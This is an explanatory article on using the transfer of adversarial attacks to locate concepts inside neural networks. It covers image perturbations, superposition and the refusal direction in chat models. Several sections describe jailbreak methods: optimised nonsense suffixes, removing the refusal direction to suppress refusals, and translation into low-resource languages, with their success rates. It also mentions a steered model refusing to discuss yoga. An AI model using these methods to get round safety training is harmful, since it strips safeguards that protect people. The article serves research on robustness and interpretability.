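# Using the transfer of adversarial attacks to locate concepts inside AI models

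## What attack transfer is and what it might reveal

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or constructed to make an AI model behave in a way its developers did not intend. People usually build one for a particular setting, such as a certain model, request or language, but it often works in other settings too, which is called attack transfer. The setting someone builds the attack for is the source condition, and the setting they then try it in is the target condition.

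Transfer matters for security because an attacker can develop an attack on a model they control and then use it against one they don't. It may also be useful for research. If an attack built on English text still works when the text is translated into Swahili, perhaps it disturbs something inside the model that the two languages share, such as a concept. Comparing which attacks transfer and which fail might then help locate that concept, though how much it helps depends on exactly what changed between the two conditions.

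### Two examples

The standard example comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they started with photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to see. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the paper's illustration as an ostrich.

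The usual aim of an attack on a chat model is a jailbreak, an adversarial input that gets the model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. One family of jailbreaks adds a short string of nonsense text to the end of such a request. A search program finds the string by trying changes and keeping those that make a compliant answer more likely. A human reader would find no argument or disguise in the string. Yet Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that such strings often work on requests and models that were not used in the search.

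### How researchers first noticed transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network can also fool another that shared none of its training images, though it had seemed natural to expect the alterations to be specific to one training run. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and altered digits to fool one network. By construction, the altered digits fooled that network every time. A network of the same design trained on the other half got 5.9% of them wrong, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size. When the adversarial changes were enlarged by about half, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the enlarged size.

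*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) found that different models tend to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a very simple classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, out of nine possible wrong digits. There would be no reason to expect such agreement if adversarial inputs came from the quirks of individual, overfitted models. The paper proposed that networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so that many tiny changes to the pixels add up, and that models trained on the same task learn similar functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that networks behave less linearly along adversarial directions than along random ones, which is evidence against the linear explanation. Models could still learn similar functions without being linear,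 so this remains a plausible reason for transfer between models.

### Activations, directions and features

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which are learned in training and fixed afterward, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A large language model has one list of activations for each token at each layer, often thousands of numbers long.

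Two numbers specify a point on a map, and a thousand numbers specify a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives the proportions in which to change the numbers, as "north-east" does for a map's two coordinates. We measure how far an input lies along a direction by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the results. Many researchers suppose that models represent properties such as sentiment, topic or truth this way, each along its own direction.

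A feature is an internal variable of this sort. A shared feature is one that a model uses for the same content in several conditions, or that several models have. A single unit of the network may not correspond to a feature. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that scored highest along a random direction resembled one another about as much as those that most activated a single unit. A network can also store more features than it has dimensions, in which case their directions overlap and interfere. This is called superposition.

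### The refusal direction

The best-known direction in work on jailbreaks comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)}_i \;=\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}^{(l)}_i(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}^{(l)}_i(t)$$

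Here $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_i(t)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model reads instruction $t$. The formula gives one candidate for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction. The researchers kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else.

They then intervened. To remove the direction, they replaced each activation $\mathbf{x}$ by $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length one. This sets the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ to zero and leaves the rest alone. To strengthen it, they added $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations at the layer it came from. Across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removal sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and addition produced refusals of harmless ones. One model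 declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. (Another common intervention, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what they cause.)

The same refusal direction can be used to study how a jailbreak changes a model's activations. Arditi and colleagues took one nonsense suffix that worked on a small Qwen model and compared it with random suffixes of the same length. Across 128 harmful instructions, activations stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction when a random suffix was added, but the adversarial suffix reduced that alignment to about the level of harmless instructions. The result covers only one suffix on one model, but it connects a change in the text to a change in a specific internal quantity.

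It is less certain what the refusal direction represents. Arditi and colleagues allowed that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing with a simple name. Later work has separated some of these possibilities. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal in the model GPT-OSS and found a cosine of 0.16 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven sets of prompts, covering several kinds of refusal. The typical cosines were only 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of the eleven directions raised refusals in nearly the same way. The refusal direction is therefore a dependable way to change behaviour, but it is doubtful that it identifies a particular concept. An attack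 that suppresses it has not necessarily changed how the model represents harm.

Researchers still use variations of this method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes the same difference of averages, but between prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. This ties the direction more closely to the model's behaviour than to the content of the request.

### Four ways to move an attack

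| Change of | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model, the language and the attack | The request to which the attack is attached |
| Language | The model and the meaning | Tokens, script and word order |
| Modality | The model and the meaning | The route into the model, for example pixels instead of text tokens |
| Model variant | The input, down to the last character or pixel | The weights, and with them the activations |

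Transferring an attack to another language or modality changes the surface encoding (how the content is written or presented), while transferring it to another prompt changes the meaning. For transfer between model variants, the cleanest cases are networks with the same design and training data that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

In practice, changing a prompt's language changes other things too. A model has usually had less training in Swahili than in English, especially safety training. The same change of language can also weaken some attacks and strengthen others. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared prompts in US English and Mexican Spanish on models that take both text and images. Attacks that relied on wording were weaker in Spanish, while visually explicit ones were stronger. Overall attack success fell from 27.8% in English to 22.6% in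 Spanish.

### The inference in its simplest form

English and Swahili versions of a sentence enter a model as quite different tokens. If the model uses shared features, the two versions must begin to produce similar activations at some depth. So an attack that still works when the encoding changes but the meaning doesn't probably acts after that depth, and one that fails probably acts before it.

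*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to steering, the practice of adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If steering relied on patterns of tokens, its effect should drop sharply when the script changes. French and English share many word fragments, so a token-level effect might carry over between them. The paper also includes Telugu, Bengali and Chinese, which give a harder test because their scripts differ from English.

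*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) studies attacks that make a model reveal personal details from its training data, and compares their transfer between languages with measurements of the model's activations. At the input layer, similarity between prompts depended mostly on shared tokens. In the middle layers, translations of a prompt were often closer to the original than an English paraphrase was, and towards the output the versions became less similar again. This fits the idea of merging imperfectly, because German prompts about phone numbers were an exception and the amount of internal overlap for each type of data did not match the amount that leaked.

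Suppose, for example, that a chat model gives harmful answers to 3 of 100 harmful requests in English and to 4 of the same 100 in Swahili. An experimenter tries two attacks. One wraps each request in a fictional story, and the other changes the request's spelling by a fixed rule. In English, each attack raises the number of harmful answers to 60. A translator then translates the stories and requests into Swahili, and the experimenter applies the spelling rule to the Swahili words. In Swahili, the story attack produces 57 harmful answers and the spelling attack produces 6.

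The simplest interpretation is that the story attack acts on something the model uses in both languages, perhaps its estimate of whether the request is serious, while the spelling attack depends on how English is written. Both conclusions are only probable. For example, the model might have learned separately in each language to relax its refusals inside stories, in which case the attack would transfer because of two similar weaknesses, without any shared feature.

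### Where an attack acts, and whether two models are alike

The example shows how deep in one model an attack takes effect. It doesn't test whether two models have the same features, and transfer between models is weak evidence about that. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give the same output for every input but hold their information in different internal coordinates. An input-space attack, which changes the input itself, transfers perfectly between them because both networks make the same mistake on the changed input. A representation-space attack, which changes the activations or embeddings directly, will usually fail on the other network because the same numbers represent something different there.

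If an adversarial text or image transfers from one model to another, the two models respond to it alike, but possibly through different internal mechanisms. If a representation-space attack fails to transfer, the target model may still have the feature, but along a different direction. This particular ambiguity disappears when the attack is transferred between two conditions within one model, because the weights are the same in both.

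### What a transfer rate needs beside it

A transfer rate of 50% means little unless we also know how often the attack works in the source condition, how often the unwanted behaviour occurs in the target condition without an attack (the baseline rate), and whether the model understands the target condition at all.

An attack does not always succeed in its source condition. Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, and some suffixes failed on the request used to find them but worked on others. If an attack is weak in its source condition, its failure elsewhere is not evidence of where in the model it acts.

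Comparing a result with the baseline, the rate of unsafe answers without an attack, can reverse its meaning. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested an attack that rewrites requests as logical formulas. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the rate of unsafe answers in English from 11.5% to 80%. In Bengali the rate under attack was 50.5%, only 6 percentage points above the baseline of 44.5%. In Telugu the attack lowered the rate from 47.5% to 19%, but on a different set of Telugu requests it raised the same model's rate from about 51% to 78%. Some researchers account for baselines by leaving out requests that the model already answers without an attack. Another remedy is to report normalised transfer, which is the attack's increase over the baseline as a share of the largest increase possible.

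Understanding is harder to check, because a model that misunderstands a request produces neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted such replies separately, as deflections. Averaged over the models tested with plain harmful requests, harmful answers were about as common in English (15.8%) as in six African languages (17.2%). But deflections rose from 6.1% in English to 20.1% in the African languages, and refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%. In the invented example, the spelling attack might have failed in Swahili because the model could no longer recognize the words.

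Bad translation has a similar effect. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), using human translators instead of machine translation raised attack success by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu, so the earlier failures were due more to the translations than to the models' safeguards.

A model that fluently answers a harmful request may have failed to register that the request was harmful, or registered it and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) note in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the two cases look the same from outside. They examined activations in three models and found that a harmfulness direction computed from widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in languages such as Swahili and Khmer, including in many cases where the models did not refuse.

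## What proofs and small networks show about transfer

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so when an attack transfers, it is hard to check what the attack acted on. This is easier in small networks, because researchers can choose which features the network has to represent and can often calculate the best possible attack on it. They can also build two networks that are similar in one respect and different in another, to test which similarities transfer depends on.

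### Two networks with the same function

The two networks that Gupta and colleagues compared are such a pair. Network A turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ activations, $\phi(x)$, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

We can call the list of weights $w$ the readout. Network B holds the same information in a different code. An invertible matrix $Q$ (one whose effect can be undone) relates the two sets of activations, and B's readout makes up for the difference:

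$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w$$

B's output is therefore $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, and the two networks agree on every input.

An input-space attack changes $x$ to $x+\delta$, which is just another input, so it does exactly the same harm to both.

A representation-space attack instead adds $\delta$ to the activations. This changes A's output by $w^{\top}\delta$ and B's output by $\tilde w^{\top}\delta = w^{\top}Q\delta$. The harm to A and B is the same only if $w^{\top}Q\delta = w^{\top}\delta$. Every attack transfers fully only if $w^{\top}Q = w^{\top}$. A single attack requires equality only for its own $\delta$, but an arbitrary $Q$ usually won't satisfy even this weaker condition.

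Suppose each network has just two activations. A's output is its first activation, so $w = (1, 0)$. B stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second one. Adding 1 to the first activation raises A's output by 1 but doesn't change B's. An attacker who knew about the swap could raise B's output by 1 by adding 1 to its second activation instead. In general, the recoded attack $Q^{-1}\delta$ has the same effect on B as $\delta$ has on A. The original attack fails on B because B stores the same information in different coordinates.

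How much of the attack survives if $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection? For a given size, the most harmful attack on A points along the readout $w$. The harm to B divided by the harm to A is then

$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. A random rotation sends $w$ in a random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $H$ dimensions. The squares of all $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square is $1/H$ on average, and a typical coordinate has a size of around $1/\sqrt{H}$. The exact calculation gives

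$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have $H = 4096$, which makes $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ about 0.012. The effect on B therefore averages about 1.2% of the effect on A in size, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. $H$ has to quadruple for this average to halve, but the probability of strong transfer falls exponentially with $H$. For $H = 4096$, the probability that even a tenth of the effect survives, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

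Trained networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so 1.2% is not a prediction for real models. But they found the same contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks on the pixels worked nearly as well on classifiers that had played no part in building them. Attacks on hidden layers worked much less well there, although a few built at the first layer transferred to some extent. (Their tests on language models, and on models that read both images and text, mostly follow the same pattern.)

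The half of the theorem about input-space attacks is almost true by definition, but it limits what we can infer from transfer. Adversarial inputs can transfer perfectly for any invertible $Q$, so even perfect transfer gives no information about which internal coordinates the two networks use.

### What the same function implies about the inside

A rotation changes every activation but keeps all lengths and angles. If two inputs had similar activations before the rotation, they still do afterward. Other invertible matrices stretch and skew the space, so inputs that had similar activations can end up with dissimilar ones.

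In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks, which compute $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. They showed that replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$, for an invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged but can change the similarities between hidden activations almost arbitrarily. In one example, the task was to learn where items sit in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solved it perfectly while the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant, so the hierarchy was not visible in the similarities between those activations.

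If we also require the weights to be as small as possible, the similarities become fixed, and the hidden layer can only be rotated or reflected. Networks that have to tolerate noise in their weights also need representations that fit the task, but tolerating noise in the input or generalizing well doesn't require this. So if two trained networks have similar internal relations, this is partly because training favoured economical or stable solutions, since computing the same function would not be enough to make them similar.

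A more encouraging result applies to models that choose among many possible outputs, as language models do. Such a model compares its last-layer activations with a vector for each possible output and turns the results into probabilities. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the space, an invertible linear map relates their last-layer activations. But real models agree only approximately, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that approximate agreement guarantees much less. The paper constructed pairs of models whose probabilities are as close as we like, but no linear map can match their activations.

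Their construction moves the clusters of inputs and the vectors for the corresponding outputs. It also makes those vectors very long, so that each model assigns almost all the probability to one output. The two models then differ only in the relative probabilities of very unlikely outputs, which hardly affects the overall comparison. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between the representations of some classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

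Attack transfer is weaker evidence than either theorem assumes, because it shows agreement only on a limited set of unusual inputs, and often only in the label or kind of answer.

### Attack directions that digit classifiers share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much the inputs that fool two separately trained classifiers overlap. For each handwritten digit, they looked for many pixel changes, at right angles to one another, that each fooled the source network.

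Many attacks at right angles to each other can work because an attack doesn't have to point in the best direction. Suppose a change is good enough if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the effect of the best change of the same size. If the network responds roughly linearly, up to $1/\alpha^2$ such changes can be at right angles to each other, rounded down and limited by the number of pixels. With $\alpha = 0.15$, for example, the maximum is 44.

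For two fully connected networks (in which each unit receives input from the whole previous layer), the method found an average of 44 directions per digit that fooled the source, and 25 of them also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred, yet random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. Attacks can therefore transfer at a high rate even when few of the individual directions do.

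Tramèr and colleagues argue that the attacks transferred because the networks' decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, were close together. They had to move a digit an average distance of 1.64 in an adversarial direction to reach the source network's boundary, and the target network's boundary was only about 0.32 away from it. Their attacks moved digits a distance of 5, enough to cross both. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close along ordinary directions, such as the line from one digit to a digit of another class. So the networks computed similar functions in general, not only on adversarial inputs.

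The similarity may come directly from the data. In another test, the researchers took the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted every digit toward the average of the other class. They needed no model to construct this attack, but it worked on all four kinds of model they tried:

| Model | Accuracy on normal digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
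| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four models must depend to some extent on the same difference between the classes, but they could represent it in quite different ways.

However, accurate, vulnerable models don't always share their weaknesses. Linear and quadratic models trained to separate 3s from 7s were both over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two central pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A quadratic model can identify the class perfectly by multiplying the two values, but a linear model can't use them because neither is informative by itself.

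After training on these images, both models were still easy to fool, but attacks no longer transferred between them. Ordinary adversarial changes fooled the linear model, and changing signs in the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. In this case, it was correct to infer from the lack of transfer that the models relied on different features.

Only a combination of the two changes fooled both models at once. An experimenter who had only the combined attack would see it succeed on both and might conclude that the models shared a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which two models learn from separate parts of the input and an attack built on a third model, trained on the whole input, fools both. An attack with several components can transfer to two models through different components.

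### Superposition and interference

The quadratic model's special clue was easy to find because the researchers had put it there. Finding features in an ordinary network is harder, partly because of superposition.

Directions at right angles don't affect each other, but a space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 of them. If a network stores more than 20 features in that space, some of their directions have to overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When most features were zero most of the time, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. One network arranged five features in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon.

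The cost is interference. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length one, so that the activations are $\mathbf{h} = \sum_i a_i\mathbf{v}_i$. Measuring feature $j$ along its own direction gives

$$\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i).$$

The sum on the right is what the other features contribute by accident. It is usually small, because few features are active at once and some contributions cancel, but an attacker can choose inputs for which the contributions add up. If a hundred features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for $j$ by 0.5, although feature $j$ hasn't changed.

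In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition developed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship in both directions. They trained 30 networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units, and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often the features were active. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, but vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs.

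Adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs as well as normal ones, made the networks more robust and reduced superposition. Average interference was about twice as high in a network without this training as in a robust one. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to directly set the superposition in ResNet18, a realistic image classifier, so they could test only whether making it more robust changes its superposition. They compared versions that had received different amounts of adversarial training, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders were more accurate on the more robust classifiers, as we would expect if those classifiers had less superposition.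 But adversarial training might make activations easier to rebuild without reducing superposition. The result also doesn't establish that superposition makes ordinary classifiers vulnerable.

### When feature layouts agree

If attacks exploit interference, they should transfer between networks whose features overlap in the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues suggested that correlations in the training data might lead networks to share a pattern. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026).

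In their task, each input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one block per class. The correct answer is the class whose block has the largest total. The network compresses the input into a few activations, $\mathbf{h} = W_e\mathbf{x}$, and then calculates a score for each class, $\mathbf{z} = W_d\mathbf{h}$. It has fewer activations than classes, so the class directions have to overlap. The networks were more than 95% accurate. Because the rule for the correct answer is known, the researchers were able to count only attacks that changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

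The best attack is easy to derive. Let $\mathbf{w}_s$ and $\mathbf{w}_t$ be the rows of $W_d$ that produce the scores for the current class $s$ and the class $t$ that the attacker wants. A change $\boldsymbol\delta$ in the input changes the activations by $W_e\boldsymbol\delta$, and so raises $t$'s lead over $s$ by

$$(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s)^{\top}W_e\,\boldsymbol\delta.$$

For a given size of $\boldsymbol\delta$, this is largest when $\boldsymbol\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector multiplying it:

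$$\boldsymbol\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s).$$

In these networks, each class's inputs moved the activations in nearly the same direction that the network used to score that class. The attack given by the formula therefore changes the inputs for a class $i$ in proportion to $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s)$, even if $i$ is neither $s$ nor $t$. Attacks found by a standard search program closely matched the formula's, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

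Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes and two activations. Class 1 has the direction $(1,0)$, class 2 has $(0,1)$, and the attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If class 3 has the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, it overlaps equally with both, and the best attack doesn't change the inputs for class 3. If class 3 has the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the best attack changes the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions $-1$, $1$ and $-1.41$, so the largest change is to class 3, which is not part of the attacker's goal.

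The researchers also proved that rotated copies of a network have the same best attacks. If $W_e' = QW_e$ and $\mathbf{w}_c' = Q\mathbf{w}_c$ for every class, with $Q$ a rotation or reflection, then

$$(W_e')^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_t'-\mathbf{w}_s') = W_e^{\top}Q^{\top}Q(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s) = W_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s),$$

because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity. This is a special case of the result about networks A and B. The rotated copy also has the same product $W_dW_e$, so it computes the same function, and every input-space attack has to transfer.

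Their experiment adds the case of separately trained networks that don't compute exactly the same function. They trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data and compared all 45 pairs within each group. In the uncorrelated data, the inputs were active independently of one another. In the paired data, each class's inputs tended to be active together with those of one partner class. In the globally correlated data, the classes formed a circle, and the inputs of neighbouring classes were often active together.

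| Training data | Similarity of feature layouts | Attack transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity column shows how closely the angles between class directions agree across different networks with six classes and two activations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The order was the same in larger networks, but with 90 classes and 30 activations the similarity for the globally correlated data was only 0.80.

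All of these networks solved the same kind of problem with the same design, and all were vulnerable to attack, but transfer was close to zero when nothing in the data forced their layouts to agree. This is good evidence that correlations in the data can cause transfer. It is harder to tell whether similar layouts or similar functions were responsible, because the two changed together. The formula for the best attack is the difference between two rows of $W_dW_e$, a matrix that describes the network's function. This difference reflects the layout only because these networks used nearly the same directions to put information in and read it out.

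Further tests confirmed that overlap made the networks vulnerable. With as many activations as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With two activations and attacks of a fixed size, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

### What the tests on image classifiers add

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers made of the same kind of layers as language models. They compressed the activations into a few dimensions just before the final classification.

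An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. The predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the ten classes were represented in two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. Strong weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, produced a similar pattern without any deliberate compression.

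Part of this correlation comes from the measurement itself, because the last step of the classifier is linear and the same class directions determine both the predicted and the actual effects. In two dimensions, any attack that moves the activations roughly from "truck" toward "car" will affect the other classes in roughly the predicted way. The test confirms that interference shapes attacks near the output, but it provides less evidence about how the earlier layers turn pixels into features.

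Classifiers trained from different random seeds developed similar layouts, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together. The theory predicts that attacks transfer when layouts are similar. But the transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98% all come from the synthetic task, and the image tests don't show how transfer varies with layout.

The shared layouts also may not persist in larger models. When the researchers started from a vision transformer pretrained on about 14 million images, accuracy on the ten classes was close to 100%. The class directions were about equally spaced, and their order differed randomly between runs. The researchers suggest that the smaller models had similar layouts because they confused the same pairs of classes, and that a model that makes almost no mistakes has no such pattern to reproduce. Large models might still share layouts for other features or at earlier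 layers.

### Three senses of "shared representation"

These results involve at least three different things that people might mean when they say that two networks share a representation.

| Sense | What has to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | The output for every input | Any invertible recoding of the activations, if the readout compensates |
| Same relations among features | The lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them | A rotation or reflection of the whole space |
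| Same coordinates | The activations themselves, number by number | Nothing at that layer |

Networks with the same coordinates also have the same relations. But neither similarity guarantees that the networks compute the same function, since two networks could have identical activations at one layer and process them differently in later layers.

Transfer of adversarial inputs is evidence about function, and the evidence is stronger if many kinds of attack succeed. It can also be indirect evidence about how features relate to each other, but only if there is an independent reason to think that function reveals their layout. In the synthetic networks, the reason was that the directions used to write each class closely matched those used to read it. Braun and colleagues' elephant example shows that this match need not hold in other networks.

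Transfer of adversarial inputs gives no evidence about whether two networks use the same coordinates. To test that, an experimenter would have to copy a change in activations directly from one network to the other, and success would show agreement only along the direction tested. If the change fails, it may still work after conversion into the second network's coordinates, which the experimenter could estimate from both networks' activations on ordinary inputs. If a rotation were enough to make the attack work, that would support the claim that the networks share relations among features.

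Within one model, the coordinates are automatically the same. But it is unclear whether two versions of the same content activate the same features, and interference makes this harder to tell.

### Attacks that work through unrelated features

Locating a concept by attacking it is simplest if the attack changes the concept's own feature and little else. In superposition, an attack may instead change many other features slightly, and their combined interference then changes the reading for the target concept.

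An experimenter who measured only the target direction would see the expected change and might conclude that the attack acted on the concept, even if it also changed many features with no obvious connection to that concept. Gorton and Lewis observed something similar in ResNet18, where a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128, so not every attack affects so many features.

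Interference can also make transfer misleading. Two models might both represent a concept and use it in the same way, but have different features overlapping with it. An attack that worked through the overlaps in one model would then fail on the other, even though the second model also represents the concept. This is roughly what happened with uncorrelated data in the synthetic task, where every network represented the same classes but only 5% of attacks transferred. Conversely, an attack might transfer because two models have similar overlaps around a concept, even if it doesn't affect the concept's own feature.

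The same problem can arise within one language model. Suppose a nonsense suffix activates dozens of features that each have a small negative overlap with the refusal direction. It could suppress refusal after both an English request and a Swahili one, since it activates the same features each time. We could reasonably conclude that requests in both languages depend on the same refusal mechanism, but not that the two languages share a concept of harm.

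The overlapping features aren't always arbitrary. In the smaller image classifiers they reflected visual similarity, so an attack on "cat" that worked through "dog" would at least point to a similar concept. Training can also remove the ambiguity in a small network. Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training, and attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. Doing this for a concept in a large language model would require retraining the model. A more practical test is to suppress the suspected features one at a time during the attack and see which ones it depends on.

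## Whether image perturbations act on real features

The change that an adversarial attack makes to an image is called a perturbation. Because of interference, a perturbation can turn "cat" into "dog" through features that have nothing to do with dogs. It might instead add a pattern that really does distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, even though people can't see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that perturbations often do this. Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so it learns any pattern that helps predict them, visible or not. An attack can then succeed by adding the invisible patterns of another class.

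### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and that $f$ averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ allowed to each image:

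$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

To see why a classifier might rely on such a feature, suppose it has two measurements of each image, both normally distributed. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right class 84% of the time. The second averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so its sign is right 98% of the time. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the second measurement. But if an attacker shifts each measurement by 0.2 in the wrong direction, the first is still right 79% of the time, while the second is right only 2%.

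### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment tests whether perturbations contain anything that helps to classify ordinary images. For each training image in CIFAR-10, the researchers chose a new class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a cat marked "deer", for example. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

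In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each image's new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave all images of one class the same new class. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
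| Perturbed toward random classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
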